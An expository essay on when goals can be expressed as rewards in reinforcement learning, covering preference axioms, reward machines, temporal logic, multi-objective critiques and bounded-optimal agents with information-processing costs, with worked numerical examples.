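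### From a utility for histories to a reward for steps

These four axioms are enough to define a reward for each step, equal to the resulting change in the utility of the agent's history so far. These rewards add up to the utility of the complete history, so maximising their expected sum is the same as maximising expected utility. But the reward for a step may depend on everything that came before it, so calculating it may require a complete record of the past. A Markov reward, which depends only on the latest step, requires a further condition.

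Bowling and colleagues credit Silviu Pitis with being the first to analyse this problem using decision theory. In 2019 Pitis argued that a fixed discount factor cannot capture every preference that seems rational, and added three axioms to the original four to describe when a discount factor that varies with the state and action is rational.

Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh add one axiom, memorylessness, which requires that preferences between two futures from the same state not depend on how that state was reached. They prove that a preference relation can then be represented with only two numbers per step, a reward and a positive multiplier for everything that follows. Without the axiom, the representation may require a separate number for every history.

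Memorylessness still permits some strange preferences. Suppose a traveller on a two-leg journey prefers the scenic version of each leg to the dull one when he considers that leg alone. The scenic first leg has a reward of 1 and multiplies the value of the second leg by 0.1, while the dull first leg has a reward of 0 and a multiplier of 1. If the second leg is worth 10 when scenic and 9 when dull, two scenic legs are worth 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 2 and two dull legs are worth 0 + 1 × 9 = 9, so he prefers two dull legs to two scenic ones. A stronger axiom, which Shakerinava and Ravanbakhsh call additivity, rules this out by requiring every multiplier to be 1, which gives an undiscounted sum of rewards.

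Bowling and colleagues' fifth axiom, *temporal γ-indifference*, allows discounting but limits it. Write t·A for lottery A with step t added at the front, and ~ for "exactly as good as". For every step t there must be a number γ, between 0 and 1, such that for all lotteries A and B

1/(1+γ) (t·A) + γ/(1+γ) B ~ 1/(1+γ) (t·B) + γ/(1+γ) A

The fractions are probabilities. If γ is 1, both sides are coin tosses between A and B, and the person doesn't care which of the two the extra step delays. If γ is ½, the fractions are ⅔ and ⅓. Let t be a step of waiting with no value in itself, A a delivery and B no delivery. Under the axiom, a ⅔ chance of a delivery after waiting is then as good as a ⅓ chance of an immediate one.

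In terms of utility, the axiom becomes

u(t·A) − u(t·B) = γ(t) × [u(A) − u(B)]

so a step at the front shrinks the difference between two futures by the factor γ(t), or leaves it unchanged. Now let B be the empty history and set its utility to 0. Then t·B is just the step t, and calling its utility the reward r(t) gives

u(t·h) = r(t) + γ(t) u(h)

for every history h. Applying this repeatedly to a history of three steps gives r(t₁) + γ(t₁)r(t₂) + γ(t₁)γ(t₂)r(t₃). A constant γ below 1 makes this the discounted return from the earlier section, γ = 1 makes it a plain total, and γ = 0 at some step ends the count there.

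Bowling and colleagues prove that a preference relation satisfies all five axioms if and only if a reward and discount of this form represent it. The preferences determine the rewards except for their unit, and they also determine γ(t) unless everything that could follow the step is equally good. On this account, the discount factor is part of the goal, so choosing it only to help a learning algorithm can misstate the goal.

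The fifth axiom rules out preferences in which an earlier step reverses the ranking of what comes later. A diner who wants white wine after fish and red wine after beef has such preferences. The axiom also rules out steps that magnify later differences, since γ(t) can't exceed 1. Memorylessness also rules out the diner's preferences, but it allows such magnification. Apart from steps with γ(t) = 0, the fifth axiom is memorylessness with this upper limit.

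The preferences may belong to a designer rather than the agent. Bowling and colleagues show that the theorem still holds if the designer calculates the reward from her own observations. An employer can therefore base a courier's reward on complaints the courier never sees.

### Acceptable policies that no reward picks out

Abel and colleagues ask a narrower question about Alice, the designer from the first section. If she knows the environment and divides the agent's policies into acceptable and unacceptable ones, can she always find a Markov reward that gives every acceptable policy a higher value than every unacceptable one?

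A bus starts at the harbour and goes back and forth between there and the market, whatever the driver does. At each stop he opens the left or the right door. The passengers only want him to use the same door at both stops. The acceptable policies are therefore "left at both" and "right at both". Let g₁ be the reward for opening the left door at the market and g₂ the reward for opening the right one.

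- "Left at both" must beat "left at the harbour, right at the market", so g₁ > g₂.
- "Right at both" must beat "right at the harbour, left at the market", so g₂ > g₁.

No numbers satisfy both conditions. Abel and colleagues prove the result with the opposite case, in which the acceptable policies take *different* actions in the two states, and show that changing the discount factor or the transition probabilities doesn't help in that case. They mention "always move in the same direction" on a grid as another inexpressible task. Bowling and colleagues trace the failure to the fifth axiom. For the passengers, as for the diner, an earlier step reverses the ranking of later ones.

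Abel and colleagues describe a second, less interesting kind of failure. If two policies differ only in a state that the agent never reaches, no reward can make one better than the other when both are evaluated from the start state. Bowling and colleagues reply that the two policies produce identical histories, so nobody who cares about outcomes has a reason to prefer one to the other.

Whether reward can express a goal also depends on how much Alice demands. Suppose the bus only has to open its left door at one or both of its two stops. If Alice wants all three acceptable policies to have the same value, the two doors must earn equal rewards at each stop, so the unacceptable policy, opening the right door at both, ties with them. If she only wants the acceptable policies to beat the unacceptable one, a reward of 1 each time the left door opens is enough.

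A single policy is easy to express as reward. Alice can give a reward of 1 for each action that agrees with the policy and 0 for any other, and every policy that behaves differently in a state it reaches gets less reward. But she must know the policy in advance, so this shows little about whether reward is a good way to state goals.

Abel and colleagues give an efficient test for whether a suitable reward exists. For each acceptable policy, and each unacceptable policy that differs from an acceptable one in a single state, the algorithm calculates how often the policy takes each action in each state, discounting later times. A linear program can then look for rewards that give all the acceptable policies the same value and make that value exceed those of the unacceptable policies by the largest possible margin. If the largest margin is zero, no suitable reward exists.

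Checking only the neighbours is enough because any policy can be improved by changing its action in one state at a time until it is optimal. A path of improvements from an unacceptable policy to an acceptable one must pass through a neighbour. Since that neighbour is worse than every acceptable policy, the policy at the start of the path is too. The method needs rewards that can take any numerical value. With only a fixed, finite set of permitted rewards, a version of the problem becomes NP-hard, meaning no known algorithm solves it efficiently in every case.

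To find out how often no reward can express a goal, Abel and colleagues drew 200 random sets of acceptable policies for each setting they tested, mostly in a process with four states and three actions. They varied the number of states, actions and acceptable policies, the discount factor, the randomness of the transitions and how much the acceptable policies differed from each other. In nearly every setting, some sets had no matching reward. Failures were more common when the acceptable policies had to tie exactly and when they differed more from each other. The experiment shows that failures also occur outside specially constructed examples. It is weaker evidence about people's actual goals, because a random set of policies rarely serves a purpose.

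In another test, the agent moved on a small grid with a goal and a fire, and slipped sideways 35% of the time. Only two policies were acceptable, both very cautious. Next to the fire, they chose moves that could not take the agent into it, and relied on slips to make progress. With a reward from the linear program, a standard learning algorithm quickly found one of these policies. With the usual reward of +1 at the goal and −1 in the fire, the same algorithm settled on slightly different behaviour, because that reward makes other policies optimal.

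Abel and colleagues prove that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments even though no single reward works in all of them. Alice therefore needs to know where Bob, her learning agent, will operate before she can choose his reward.

### Repair by memory

The bus driver's problem disappears if the state includes the door he opened last. Alice can then give him a reward of 1 whenever he opens that door again. This reward depends on the past, but only on the last door he opened, which the state now includes.

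A *reward machine* does this systematically. It is a small automaton that changes state when certain events occur and determines the reward at each step. *Reward Machines* (Toro Icarte, Klassen and colleagues, 2020) describes a robot that has to fetch coffee and bring it to an office without breaking any decorations on the way. The machine has two working states, "no coffee yet" and "carrying coffee", and starts in the first.

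| Machine state | Event | Next machine state | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No coffee yet | Robot reaches the coffee | Carrying coffee | 0 |
| No coffee yet | Robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |
| Carrying coffee | Robot reaches the office without breaking a decoration | End | 1 |
| Carrying coffee | Robot breaks a decoration | End | 0 |

Any other event leaves the machine's state unchanged and gives no reward. Reaching the office gives a reward of 1 if the robot has coffee and 0 if it doesn't, so the reward is Markov in the pair of the robot's position and the machine's state, but not in the position alone. If the robot has 100 possible positions, the pair has 200 possible values besides the end state. Bellman's equation holds for these as usual, and a simple optimal policy exists. A courier who must collect a signature before handing over a parcel needs a machine with the same structure.

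Someone also has to supply a labelling function, which recognises events such as "reached the coffee" from the raw states of the environment. Toro Icarte and colleagues show that a reward machine with one state can express any Markov reward. With more states, it can express exactly those rewards that depend on the history through finitely many regular expressions, the patterns used in text search. These patterns can describe sequences, loops and either-or conditions, but they can't count without a limit, because a machine with finitely many states can distinguish only finitely many counts. A reward machine therefore can't express a reward for visiting the depot exactly as often as the harbour if the number of visits has no upper bound.

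Knowing the machine can speed up learning. If the robot enters the office before it has any coffee, an ordinary learner finds out only that this earns nothing. The method Toro Icarte and colleagues call counterfactual experience also works out what would have happened in every other machine state, so the robot learns from the same visit how to deliver coffee once it has some. In its tabular form, the method converges to an optimal policy if the robot keeps trying every action in every situation.

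A second method splits the task into subtasks, one for each change of machine state, and can settle on a worse policy. Each subtask rewards the robot for finishing quickly, so the robot goes to the nearest coffee machine even when using another would make the whole trip to the office shorter. The resulting policy is optimal for each subtask but not for the original goal.

### Goals in temporal logic

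Linear temporal logic is a more compact way to state such goals. It extends ordinary logic with operators for time, including F for "at some point from now on" and G for "at every point from now on". The coffee task becomes

F(coffee and F office) and G(not broken)

A computer can translate formulas about finite runs into reward machines. Some formulas about endless runs are harder to turn into rewards, because no finite history can determine whether they hold. One example is "always return to the depot eventually", since the courier might stop returning after any number of visits or come back after any absence.

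Goals about endless runs can also be impossible to learn reliably. Suppose a driver takes one of two roads every day forever and wants never to get stuck. One road is safe and the other traps his van with probability q on each trip, but he doesn't know which is which. Always taking the safe road achieves his goal with probability 1, while always taking the other achieves it with probability 0, however small q is, because the van is certain to get stuck eventually. If q is far below one in a thousand, a thousand trial trips will probably reveal no difference between the roads. Since q can be any positive number, no number of trials fixed in advance can guarantee even a nearly optimal choice.

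A deadline removes this difficulty. Over 100 trips, the dangerous road traps the van with probability at most 100q, so a q too small to detect hardly matters. Discounting has a similar effect, though it again favours speed as well as success.

### What later reward machines add

*Reinforcement Learning with Symbolic Reward Machines* (Krug and Neider, 2026) extends reward machines by removing the need for a labelling function. Its machines change state according to formulas about the raw observations, such as "the first coordinate is at least 3". The version of the learning algorithm that is given the machine in advance converges to an optimal policy under the same conditions as ordinary Q-learning, a standard method that estimates the value of each action in each state.

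Another version learns the machine as well. It begins with a single machine state and predicts the reward at each step. When a prediction is wrong, it stores the run as a counterexample, builds a new machine that fits all stored runs, and starts learning the policy again. In Krug and Neider's experiments, which included continuous positions, the symbolic machines matched the results of existing reward-machine methods and did better than learners without them. Symbolic machines save the designer work, but they don't express more goals than an ordinary machine with a well-chosen labelling function.

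*Expressive Reward Synthesis with the Runtime Monitoring Language* (Donnelly, Ferrando and Belardinelli, 2025) enlarges the set of goals that can be expressed as reward. Its reward machines can store values and compare them later. Under one specification, if an agent moves north some distance, it must next move south the same distance. An ordinary reward machine would need a separate state for each distance. However, the new machines may have infinitely many states, so the guarantees for finite processes do not automatically apply.

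*Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Reward Machines* (Corazza, Gavran and Neider, 2025) deals with noisy rewards. In its example, a miner must find equipment, dig up gold or platinum and take it to market, where the price varies at random. A program inferring an ordinary reward machine from these payments may find none that fits, or produce a huge one that treats every price change as part of the task. A stochastic reward machine outputs a probability distribution over rewards rather than a fixed reward. Corazza and colleagues prove that two machines lead to the same optimal policies if their average rewards agree for every sequence of events. Noise therefore makes a goal harder to infer but doesn't change which goals can be expressed.

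Including the complete history in the state makes any reward Markov. The fifth axiom then imposes no real restriction, but the number of states grows very rapidly with the length of the run, and the agent rarely sees the same state twice. Adding memory to the state therefore helps only when a short summary of the past is enough. It does not help with a goal that breaks one of the first four axioms, since those already concern complete histories.

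### Is one number enough?

In *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning*, Abel and colleagues use incomparable values to challenge completeness. They cite the philosopher Ruth Chang, who argues that one thing can only be greater than another in some respect, such as length or mass. There may be no such respect in which to compare happiness and justice. Being unable to compare two options differs from being indifferent between them. If one of two jobs offered an extra dollar, someone who had been indifferent would take it, but someone who couldn't compare the jobs might still be just as undecided.

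An agent still has to act when its designer's ranking of outcomes is incomplete, and any reward it maximises will fill in the missing comparisons. The designer's ability to choose a number doesn't show that the number represents her preferences. One alternative is to keep the incomplete ranking and accept any policy that no other policy beats. As Bowling and colleagues note, Robert Aumann developed a theory of utility without completeness in 1962.

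Strict priorities violate continuity. *Scalar reward is not enough* (Vamplew, Smith and colleagues, 2021), a reply to Silver and his co-authors, points out that a single number can't represent a ranking in which one objective always comes before another. In practice, a large enough penalty for failure often leads to the same choice as a strict priority, as it did with dead ends in the previous section. But no single penalty works in every environment, because the difference in the chance of success between two options can be arbitrarily small. A designer can therefore safely replace a strict priority with a reward only if they know the environment.

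Attitudes to risk can violate independence. *Three Dogmas* cites the classic evidence, the Allais paradox. Many people prefer a guaranteed million dollars to a gamble with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. But many of the same people prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. The only difference between the two pairs is that an 89% chance of a million in both options of the first pair becomes an 89% chance of nothing in the second. According to independence, a change common to both options shouldn't affect the choice.

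Some forms of caution don't cause this problem. The courier who judged payments by their square root obeys the first four axioms, because the square root is his utility for an outcome. If he earns several payments in one run and cares about the square root of their total, a reward can still express his goal as long as he remembers the total so far.

A penalty for variance is different because the best policy can depend on past payments. Bowling and colleagues describe an agent that first receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses whether to receive a further 0 or 1. Suppose it maximises the average total minus λ times the variance of the total. Always taking the extra 1 gives an average of 1.5 and a variance of 0.25, while choosing the opposite of the first payment always gives a total of 1. The second policy is better if λ exceeds 2, but the agent must remember the first payment to follow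 it. Bowling and colleagues attribute this case to the fifth axiom and propose adding memory.

With memory, a reward can have the same best policy here, for example a reward of 1 whenever the total is exactly 1. But the variance penalty also violates independence. With λ = 3, a certain payment of 1 scores 1 and a certain payment of 0 scores 0. If each is mixed half and half with a payment of 0, the first mixture scores 0.5 − 3 × 0.25 = −0.25 and the second still scores 0. The ranking has reversed, and an expected sum of rewards cannot represent such a ranking, however much memory is added.

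Vamplew and colleagues focus mainly on conflicts between objectives. Silver and his co-authors had argued that a single reward can represent weighted combinations of objectives. Vamplew and colleagues reply that some sensible compromises are not best under any weights. Suppose one taxi policy scores 10 for safety and 0 for speed, a second scores 0 for safety and 10 for speed, and a third scores 4 for each. If safety has weight w and speed 1 − w, the third policy always scores 4, while the better of the other two scores at least 5. But a passenger who judges each policy by its lower score would choose the third.

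This objection applies to weighted sums, but a single number can combine objectives in other ways. If the passenger cares about the worse score on each trip, the designer can record both scores during the trip and give the smaller one as the reward at the end, which is an ordinary reward with memory. If she cares about the worse of the two *long-run averages*, no reward expresses her goal, because her preferences violate the independence axiom. Tossing a coin before each trip to choose between the two extreme policies gives an average of 5 on both scores. She prefers this to the compromise, even though she prefers the compromise to either extreme policy alone.

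Bowling and colleagues cite a result by Miura that multi-dimensional Markov rewards, which use several numbers instead of one, can express strictly more goals than scalar ones, though this violates at least one of the axioms. In the bus example, suppose the first reward is +1 for opening the left door at the harbour and −1/γ for opening it at the market, the second reward is the negative of the first, and the discounted total of each must be at least zero. "Left at both" and "right at both" give totals of zero and pass, while either policy that changes doors makes one total negative and fails. Together, the two limits express the goal of opening the same door at both stops, which no single Markov reward can express.

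Vamplew and colleagues also appeal to biology. Evolution selects for reproductive success alone, but it has produced animals with separate drives for food, water, social contact and the avoidance of pain, which operate on different timescales. An injured animal must respond to pain at once but can put off eating for hours or days. This is good evidence that animals use several signals to guide behaviour, but weaker evidence against the reward hypothesis, because a single utility that depends on hunger, injury and everything else could in principle rank the same outcomes. Bowling and colleagues similarly argue that the many experiments in which people violate the axioms concern how people behave, and that their goals may still be consistent. This reply assumes that people have consistent goals behind their inconsistent choices.

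Separate rewards have a practical advantage even when one number could express the goal. Vamplew and colleagues point out that an agent that records safety, speed and energy use separately can learn good policies for many weightings at once. If its owner later decides that safety matters more, the agent can switch policies almost immediately. An agent trained only on the combined reward has no record of how much of it came from safety, and may have to learn the task again.

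## How does the definition change when thinking itself uses resources?

Except for the language models whose reasoning tokens carried a penalty, the agents so far have found their policies without using any resources. But an antelope that sees a predator needs time to decide where to run. Ortega and Braun (2012) point out in *Thermodynamics as a theory of decision-making with information processing costs* that the predator would probably eat the antelope before it could compare every possible flight path. A method that quickly picks a decent direction is therefore better than one that reliably finds the best direction.

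The courier has the same problem if his route planner is slow. Suppose a rule of thumb immediately gives him a route of ten steps, while the planner takes 20 steps of time to find a route of eight. The shorter route is the better action, but he arrives after 28 steps with the planner and after ten with the rule of thumb. If each step of delay multiplies the value of the delivery by 0.99, the delivery keeps 0.75 of its original value with the planner and 0.90 with the rule of thumb. If he makes the same trip every day and can remember the route, the planner saves two steps per trip, which makes up for the 20 steps of planning after ten trips.

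Russell and Subramanian (1995), in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents*, call an agent *calculatively rational* if it eventually returns what would have been the best choice when it started thinking. They note that a chess program can have this property and still take 10⁵⁰ times too long to move.

### Deciding how long to decide

An obvious remedy is to treat thinking as one more action that uses resources. The statistician I. J. Good proposed this in 1971 under the name "type II rationality", which means maximising expected utility after accounting for the resources used in deliberation. Hüllermeier, Mohr and colleagues (2021), in *Automated Machine Learning, Bounded Rationality, and Rational Metareasoning*, describe the central quantity as the value of computation. A calculation is worth doing if the expected improvement in the decision outweighs the resources it uses. If three steps of calculation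 have a 50% chance of revealing a route ten steps shorter, the courier should calculate, because he expects to save five steps by using three. If the chance is only 20%, he expects to save two and should set off without calculating.

To apply this rule, he has to know whether the chance is 50% or 20%, and estimating it takes time too. He could ask whether the estimate is worth making, but answering that question also takes time, and so on without end. Hüllermeier and colleagues likewise point out that deciding how to use resources itself uses resources, and the agent has only a limited amount.

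Russell and Subramanian use Good's own example, a chess program that chooses which positions to examine, to show how demanding the ideal is. For each move, a type II rational program would carry out whichever examination leads to the best move within the time limit. Finding that examination is often harder than the original problem of choosing a move. A very short examination may happen to end on the best move, but nobody could identify it without already knowing the move. Real chess programs use simple rules to limit how far they look ahead. These rules are useful, but a standard that applies to one decision at a time cannot justify them, because in many positions some other calculation would have done better.

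Bounded optimality compares whole programs instead. A program includes its rules for when to stop thinking, and the time spent applying them counts along with everything else it does, so the agent needs no further level of deliberation. If elaborate planning about how to plan makes a program too slow, a simpler program scores higher.

Finding the best program may itself take a lot of resources, which the definition doesn't count. Leaving them out is reasonable when a designer does the work once and the program then makes thousands of decisions, as with the courier's daily trip, but less so when the program will make only one decision. Russell and Subramanian observe that bounded optimality and type II rationality coincide in the single-decision case.

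Automated machine learning, in which a program chooses a learning method for a set of data, faces the same problem in practice. To evaluate a method, the program usually has to train a model with it, which takes up much of the available time. Hüllermeier and colleagues describe one such program, ML-Plan, that decides when to stop looking for new methods and start re-examining the most promising ones. Their impression is that existing programs don't make such decisions in a provably optimal way.

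### Perfect and bounded-optimal agents

Russell and Subramanian begin with an agent function f, which gives an action for every sequence of observations. "Do nothing" counts as an action, so an agent that thinks for an hour has a function that returns "do nothing" throughout that hour. Let **E** be a set of environments with a probability for each, and V(f, **E**) the expected utility of what happens when the agent acts according to f. A perfectly rational agent has the function

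f_opt = argmax over all f of V(f, **E**)

where "argmax" means the candidate with the highest value. The candidates include functions that no machine could compute in time.

Now let M be a machine and L the finite set of programs it can run. Running a program l on M produces some agent function, and V(l, M, **E**) is the value of that function. A bounded-optimal agent has the program

l_opt = argmax over l in L of V(l, M, **E**)

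As before, optimality depends on which policies are available. The bounded-optimal agent has the best policy among those its machine can carry out on time. A policy can be computable but too slow to be one of these. For example, a program that searches a chess game to the end would find a perfect move, but on an ordinary computer in a tournament it would run out of time and lose.

In the earlier stopping problem, no policy was optimal because waiting one more step always gave a better result. Here an optimal program must exist, because a finite set of programs always has a best member. A computer with eight megabytes of memory can hold about 2 to the power 2²⁶ different programs, and at least one of them has the best expected results in tournament chess. Knowing that such a program exists doesn't help anyone find it, and Russell and Subramanian don't claim to know which it is.

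The definition doesn't require the program to reason or to represent its goal. The designer specifies the utility, and a table of reflexes can be bounded-optimal if the machine is slow enough. Changing the hardware can also make a different program optimal, even if the task and the environment stay the same.

### Sorting the mail

To show that bounded-optimal programs can be constructed, Russell and Subramanian study a machine that sorts letters into bins by reading their postcodes. The machine jams if it doesn't act before the next letter arrives. They consider programs that are sequences of ready-made rules. Each rule has a running time and a quality, which is the expected utility of the action it recommends. When time runs out, the machine follows the highest-quality rule that has finished.

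Suppose a quick rule takes two seconds and reads 60% of postcodes correctly, while a slow rule takes five seconds and reads 90% correctly. A correctly sorted letter is worth 1 and any other letter 0. The table gives the expected value per letter under three kinds of time pressure.

| Program | Next letter after exactly 6 seconds | No deadline, but each second costs 0.12 | Next letter at a random time within 10 seconds |
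|---|---|---|---|
| Quick | 0.60 | 0.36 | 0.48 |
| Slow | 0.90 | 0.30 | 0.45 |
| Quick, then slow | 0.60 | 0.06 | 0.57 |

Russell and Subramanian prove that one rule is always enough when the deadline is known or when each unit of time used lowers the result's value by the same amount. When the deadline is uncertain, a sequence of rules can do better than any one rule. In the last column, the quick rule provides an answer in case the next letter comes early, and the slow rule improves on it if there is time.

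In their simulation, the rules were 40 neural networks with running times from 1 to 40 seconds. They assumed that a network that runs for t seconds reads a postcode correctly with probability 1 − e^(−0.9t), which is 59% for a one-second network and 83% for a two-second one. The machine could also reject a letter instantly. An optimal sequence never needs to run a worse rule after a better one, which leaves 2⁴⁰ sequences, about a trillion. Dynamic programming, which builds up a solution from smaller problems, finds the best sequence in roughly a million steps.

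The best sequence and the best single network both performed best at about six letters per minute. At that rate, the sequence did about 7% better on the same hardware. Its advantage grew as arrival times became less predictable. A cruder policy, which chose the network that would finish in time for half the letters, did as well as the best single network when letters came every two seconds or faster, but far worse when they came more than five seconds apart.

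The result depends on the assumed relationship between running time and accuracy, and the designer has to know the distribution of arrival times. "Optimal" here also means the best sequence of the given rules, so a different kind of program might do better. Russell and Subramanian relax the assumption that the rules are given by letting a learning algorithm supply them. If each learned rule is within ε of the best rule with the same running time, and each estimate of a rule's quality is within δ of the truth, the resulting program is at most ε + 2δ worse than the bounded-optimal one.

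### Optimal except for the speed of the machine

For larger problems, an exactly bounded-optimal program is usually out of reach, and a small change of hardware might replace it with another. Computer scientists handle a similar difficulty by ignoring constant factors when they compare the speeds of algorithms. Russell and Subramanian do the same with *asymptotic bounded optimality*. A program l has this property if there are fixed numbers k and n₀ such that

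V*(l, kM, n) ≥ V*(l′, M, n)

for every rival program l′ and every n above n₀. Here n measures the complexity of the environment, V* is a program's value in the worst environment of that complexity, and kM is the same machine running k times as fast. The program may be inferior on the original machine, but a fixed increase in speed makes up for that, however complex the environment becomes.

This weaker standard makes it possible to build one program for many kinds of time pressure. The program runs the best rule for a deadline of one second, then the best for two seconds, then four, doubling the deadline each time. Suppose a rival acts at time t. The first deadline in the series that is at least t is less than 2t, and the runs through that deadline take less than twice as long as the deadline itself, or less than 4t in total. On a machine four times as fast, the universal program therefore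 has an answer at least as good as the rival's by time t. To stop at the right time, it needs either a signal that the deadline has come or a target for the quality of its answer.

Russell and Subramanian give an example with three rules, whose qualities are 0.2, 0.5 and 0.7 and whose running times are two, five and seven seconds. The universal program runs nothing for a one-second deadline, the first rule for a two-second deadline, the first rule again for a four-second deadline, and the third rule for an eight-second deadline. This takes 11 seconds in total, or 2.75 on the faster machine, and yields a quality of 0.7. If the deadline falls at a random time within ten seconds, the optimal program for the original machine runs the first rule and then the second, but it reaches a quality of only 0.5, after seven seconds.

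The definition allows k to be any fixed number, so a program that needs a machine a billion times faster would formally qualify. Russell and Subramanian acknowledge that the property means little if k is enormous.

### Charging for information

Bounded optimality requires a detailed description of the machine. Ortega and Braun instead use a general measure of how much information an agent must process to make a choice. They assume that narrowing down a set of possibilities has a cost, and that this cost meets three conditions:

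- It depends only on the probability of what remains, given what the agent started with.
- Narrowing down in two stages costs the same in total as doing it at once.
- It is higher the less probable the remaining possibilities were.

The cost can then be proved to equal −(1/β) log p, where p is the probability and β is a constant. Picking one route out of eight equally likely ones therefore has three times the cost of picking one out of two, because it halves the possibilities three times instead of once.

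The agent starts with a default policy π₀, which is how it would act without thinking. It then chooses the policy π that maximises

Σ π(a) U(a) − (1/β) Σ π(a) log[π(a)/π₀(a)]

The first sum is the expected utility. The second measures how far π departs from the default, in units of information called nats if the logarithm is natural. (A nat is about 1.44 bits.) The solution is

π(a) = π₀(a) exp(βU(a)) / Z

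where Z is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1. To see why, one can rewrite the quantity to be maximised as (1/β) log Z minus 1/β times the information needed to get from this solution to π. That information is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals the solution.

Suppose an agent chooses between two actions with utilities 1 and 0, its default gives each a probability of ½, and β = 2. The agent then takes the better action with probability e²/(e² + 1) ≈ 0.88. Moving from 0.5 to 0.88 takes 0.33 nats, which subtracts 0.33/2 ≈ 0.16 from its expected utility and leaves a net utility of 0.88 − 0.16 = 0.72. Always taking the better action would require 0.69 nats and leave only 0.65, while keeping the default would leave 0.5. The best policy is therefore random, whereas no random policy can beat the best fixed action when thinking uses no resources.

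The agent approaches perfect rationality as β grows and falls back on its default as β approaches zero. With β at 0.5, the better action has probability 0.62, and with β at 5 it has probability 0.99. These probabilities also depend on the default. If the agent's habits already favour the better action nine times in ten, a β of 2 raises its probability to 0.985, moving only 0.06 nats from the default. If they favour the worse action nine times in ten, the same β gives the better one a probability of only 0.45. *A maximum entropy model of bounded rational decision-making with prior beliefs* (2021) notes that when the default is uniform, the formula reduces to the logit rule, a standard model of imperfect choice in economics.

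An agent can follow this policy without comparing all its options. *Information-Theoretic Bounded Rationality* (Ortega, Braun and colleagues, 2015) describes a search that draws candidates at random from the default and accepts each one with a probability that depends on its utility. In the example with two actions, the agent could always accept the better one and accept the worse one with probability e⁻² ≈ 0.14. It would then choose the better action 88% of the time and need fewer than two draws on average. In a simulation with a million candidates, the number of draws grew roughly in proportion to the parameter that corresponds to β. The number of draws doesn't depend on the number of candidates, as long as the mix of good and bad ones stays the same.

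Information is only a rough stand-in for time, memory or energy. The answer to a yes-or-no question never takes more than one bit, however hard it is to find. Checking whether a coin landed heads takes a glance, while working out whether White can force a win in chess takes more computation than anyone can carry out. *Bounded rationality for relaxing best response and mutual consistency* (2021) reports a related caveat from the economist Christopher Sims: an information measure doesn't show where the demands on resources come from. This matters to psychologists who want to explain choices, though it may not matter to economists who want to predict them.

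### The price of a nat

In the formula, 1/β is the amount of utility the agent gives up for each nat it processes. Ortega (2010), in *A Unified Framework for Resource-Bounded Autonomous Agents Interacting with Unknown Environments*, calls the corresponding constant the conversion factor between units of information and units of utility. Its value depends on both units. Earlier, a reward of 10 for delivering the parcel expressed the same goal as a reward of 1, because the ranking of policies was the same. When the agent gives up utility to process information, changing the reward from 1 to 10 changes that ranking. If the two actions have utilities 10 and 0 and β stays at 2, the agent takes the worse action only about twice in a billion choices. Dividing β by 10 restores the old policy.

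The actions and their utilities don't determine β. It could come from physics instead. Ortega and Braun point out that pushing a gas molecule into one half of a box and turning a train around both settle one bit, though they use very different amounts of energy. But someone still has to decide how much utility a unit of energy is worth.

The value of β can also come from a limit on the agent's processing capacity. *The Two Kinds of Free Energy and the Bayesian Revolution* (2020) describes a curve showing the highest expected utility an agent can achieve for each amount of processing. If the agent with two actions can process at most 0.33 nats, its best policy is the one given by β = 2. An engineer who can measure the capacity therefore doesn't have to choose β. But if someone must choose the capacity, as when a company decides how much computing power to buy, that choice amounts to choosing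 β.

Foster (2026), in *Agency as a New Organizing Abstraction for Computer Science*, similarly distinguishes a resource limit from a budget for AI agents that plan their own actions. An operating system can limit a program to one gigabyte of memory regardless of the program's purpose, but a budget has to relate the resources used to the value of the goal. A budget may cover money, time, tokens, risk and human attention at once, and an agent that trades these off against each other needs a relative value for each.

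### Longer routes that need less thought

Archer, Catenacci Volpi and colleagues (2021), in *A space of goals*, apply information costs to whole journeys. Their simulated agent moves on a square grid and pays 1 for every step until it reaches its goal. Bumping into a wall costs a step but does no other harm. The agent also pays for *decision information*, which measures how much its choice in each square differs from its average behaviour on the way to the goal. It minimises

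expected number of steps + (1/β) × decision information

The default is therefore the agent's own average behaviour. An agent that acts the same way in every square, like a walker who follows a fixed compass bearing, is counted as using no information.

Two journeys of the same length can require different amounts of information. On a five-by-five grid, with β at 100 and moves in four directions, going from a corner to the centre takes 5.42 bits, while going from the centre to that corner takes 1.42, though both journeys take four steps. To reach the corner, the agent only has to keep moving towards two walls, which stop it in the right place. To reach the centre, it has to move in different directions from different parts of the grid and stop where there is no wall.

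With a high β, the agent takes the shortest routes. As β falls, it makes more use of walls and corners. A longer route becomes optimal when the information it saves, divided by β, exceeds the number of extra steps. Suppose the courier can drive through the old town in six steps, using 5 nats of information for its decisions, or take the ring road in ten steps, using 1 nat. Adding the steps to the information divided by β gives 6 + 5/β for the old town and 10 + 1/β for the ring road, so the ring road is better if β is below 1.

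Archer and colleagues found such detours on a seven-by-seven grid that allowed diagonal moves. With β at 0.07, an agent heading for a square next to the centre did better by going to the nearest corner first and then approaching the goal diagonally. From one starting square, this lengthened the journey from four steps to at least eight but reduced the total cost by about 20%.

The most extreme case had a β of 0.01. The agent started in a corner, and its goal was the next square along the wall. Because using information was penalized so heavily, the agent used nearly the same mixture of moves everywhere, and in the corner most of those moves ran into the walls. It had a 1.6% chance per step of making the move it needed, and its total cost was 73.9. When it first aimed for the square diagonally next to the corner and then switched to a second policy for the goal, the total cost fell to 10.9.

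Archer and colleagues acknowledge that this 85% saving is unrealistically large, because their measure leaves out the resources needed to keep two policies in memory and to know which one is in use. The measure also violates the triangle inequality, which the earlier distances based on discounted arrival times always satisfied. Under the new measure, a journey by way of another square can score lower than the best direct one. Archer and colleagues conjecture that adding a suitable penalty for switching policies would restore a version of the inequality.

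If hitting a wall carried a large penalty, an agent that could process little information would stay away from walls, and corners would lose their appeal. Mountaineers use a similar detour in poor visibility. To reach a hut beside a fence, a climber aims well to the east of the hut, then turns west at the fence and follows it. This route is longer than walking straight to the hut, but the climber doesn't need an exact bearing.

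### Do people plan this way?

Resource rationality is the hypothesis that people's mental shortcuts are good uses of limited time and attention. On this view, someone talking on the phone while walking should choose a route that requires fewer decisions, even if it is longer. Archer and colleagues expect people to do this, but their results come from simulations.

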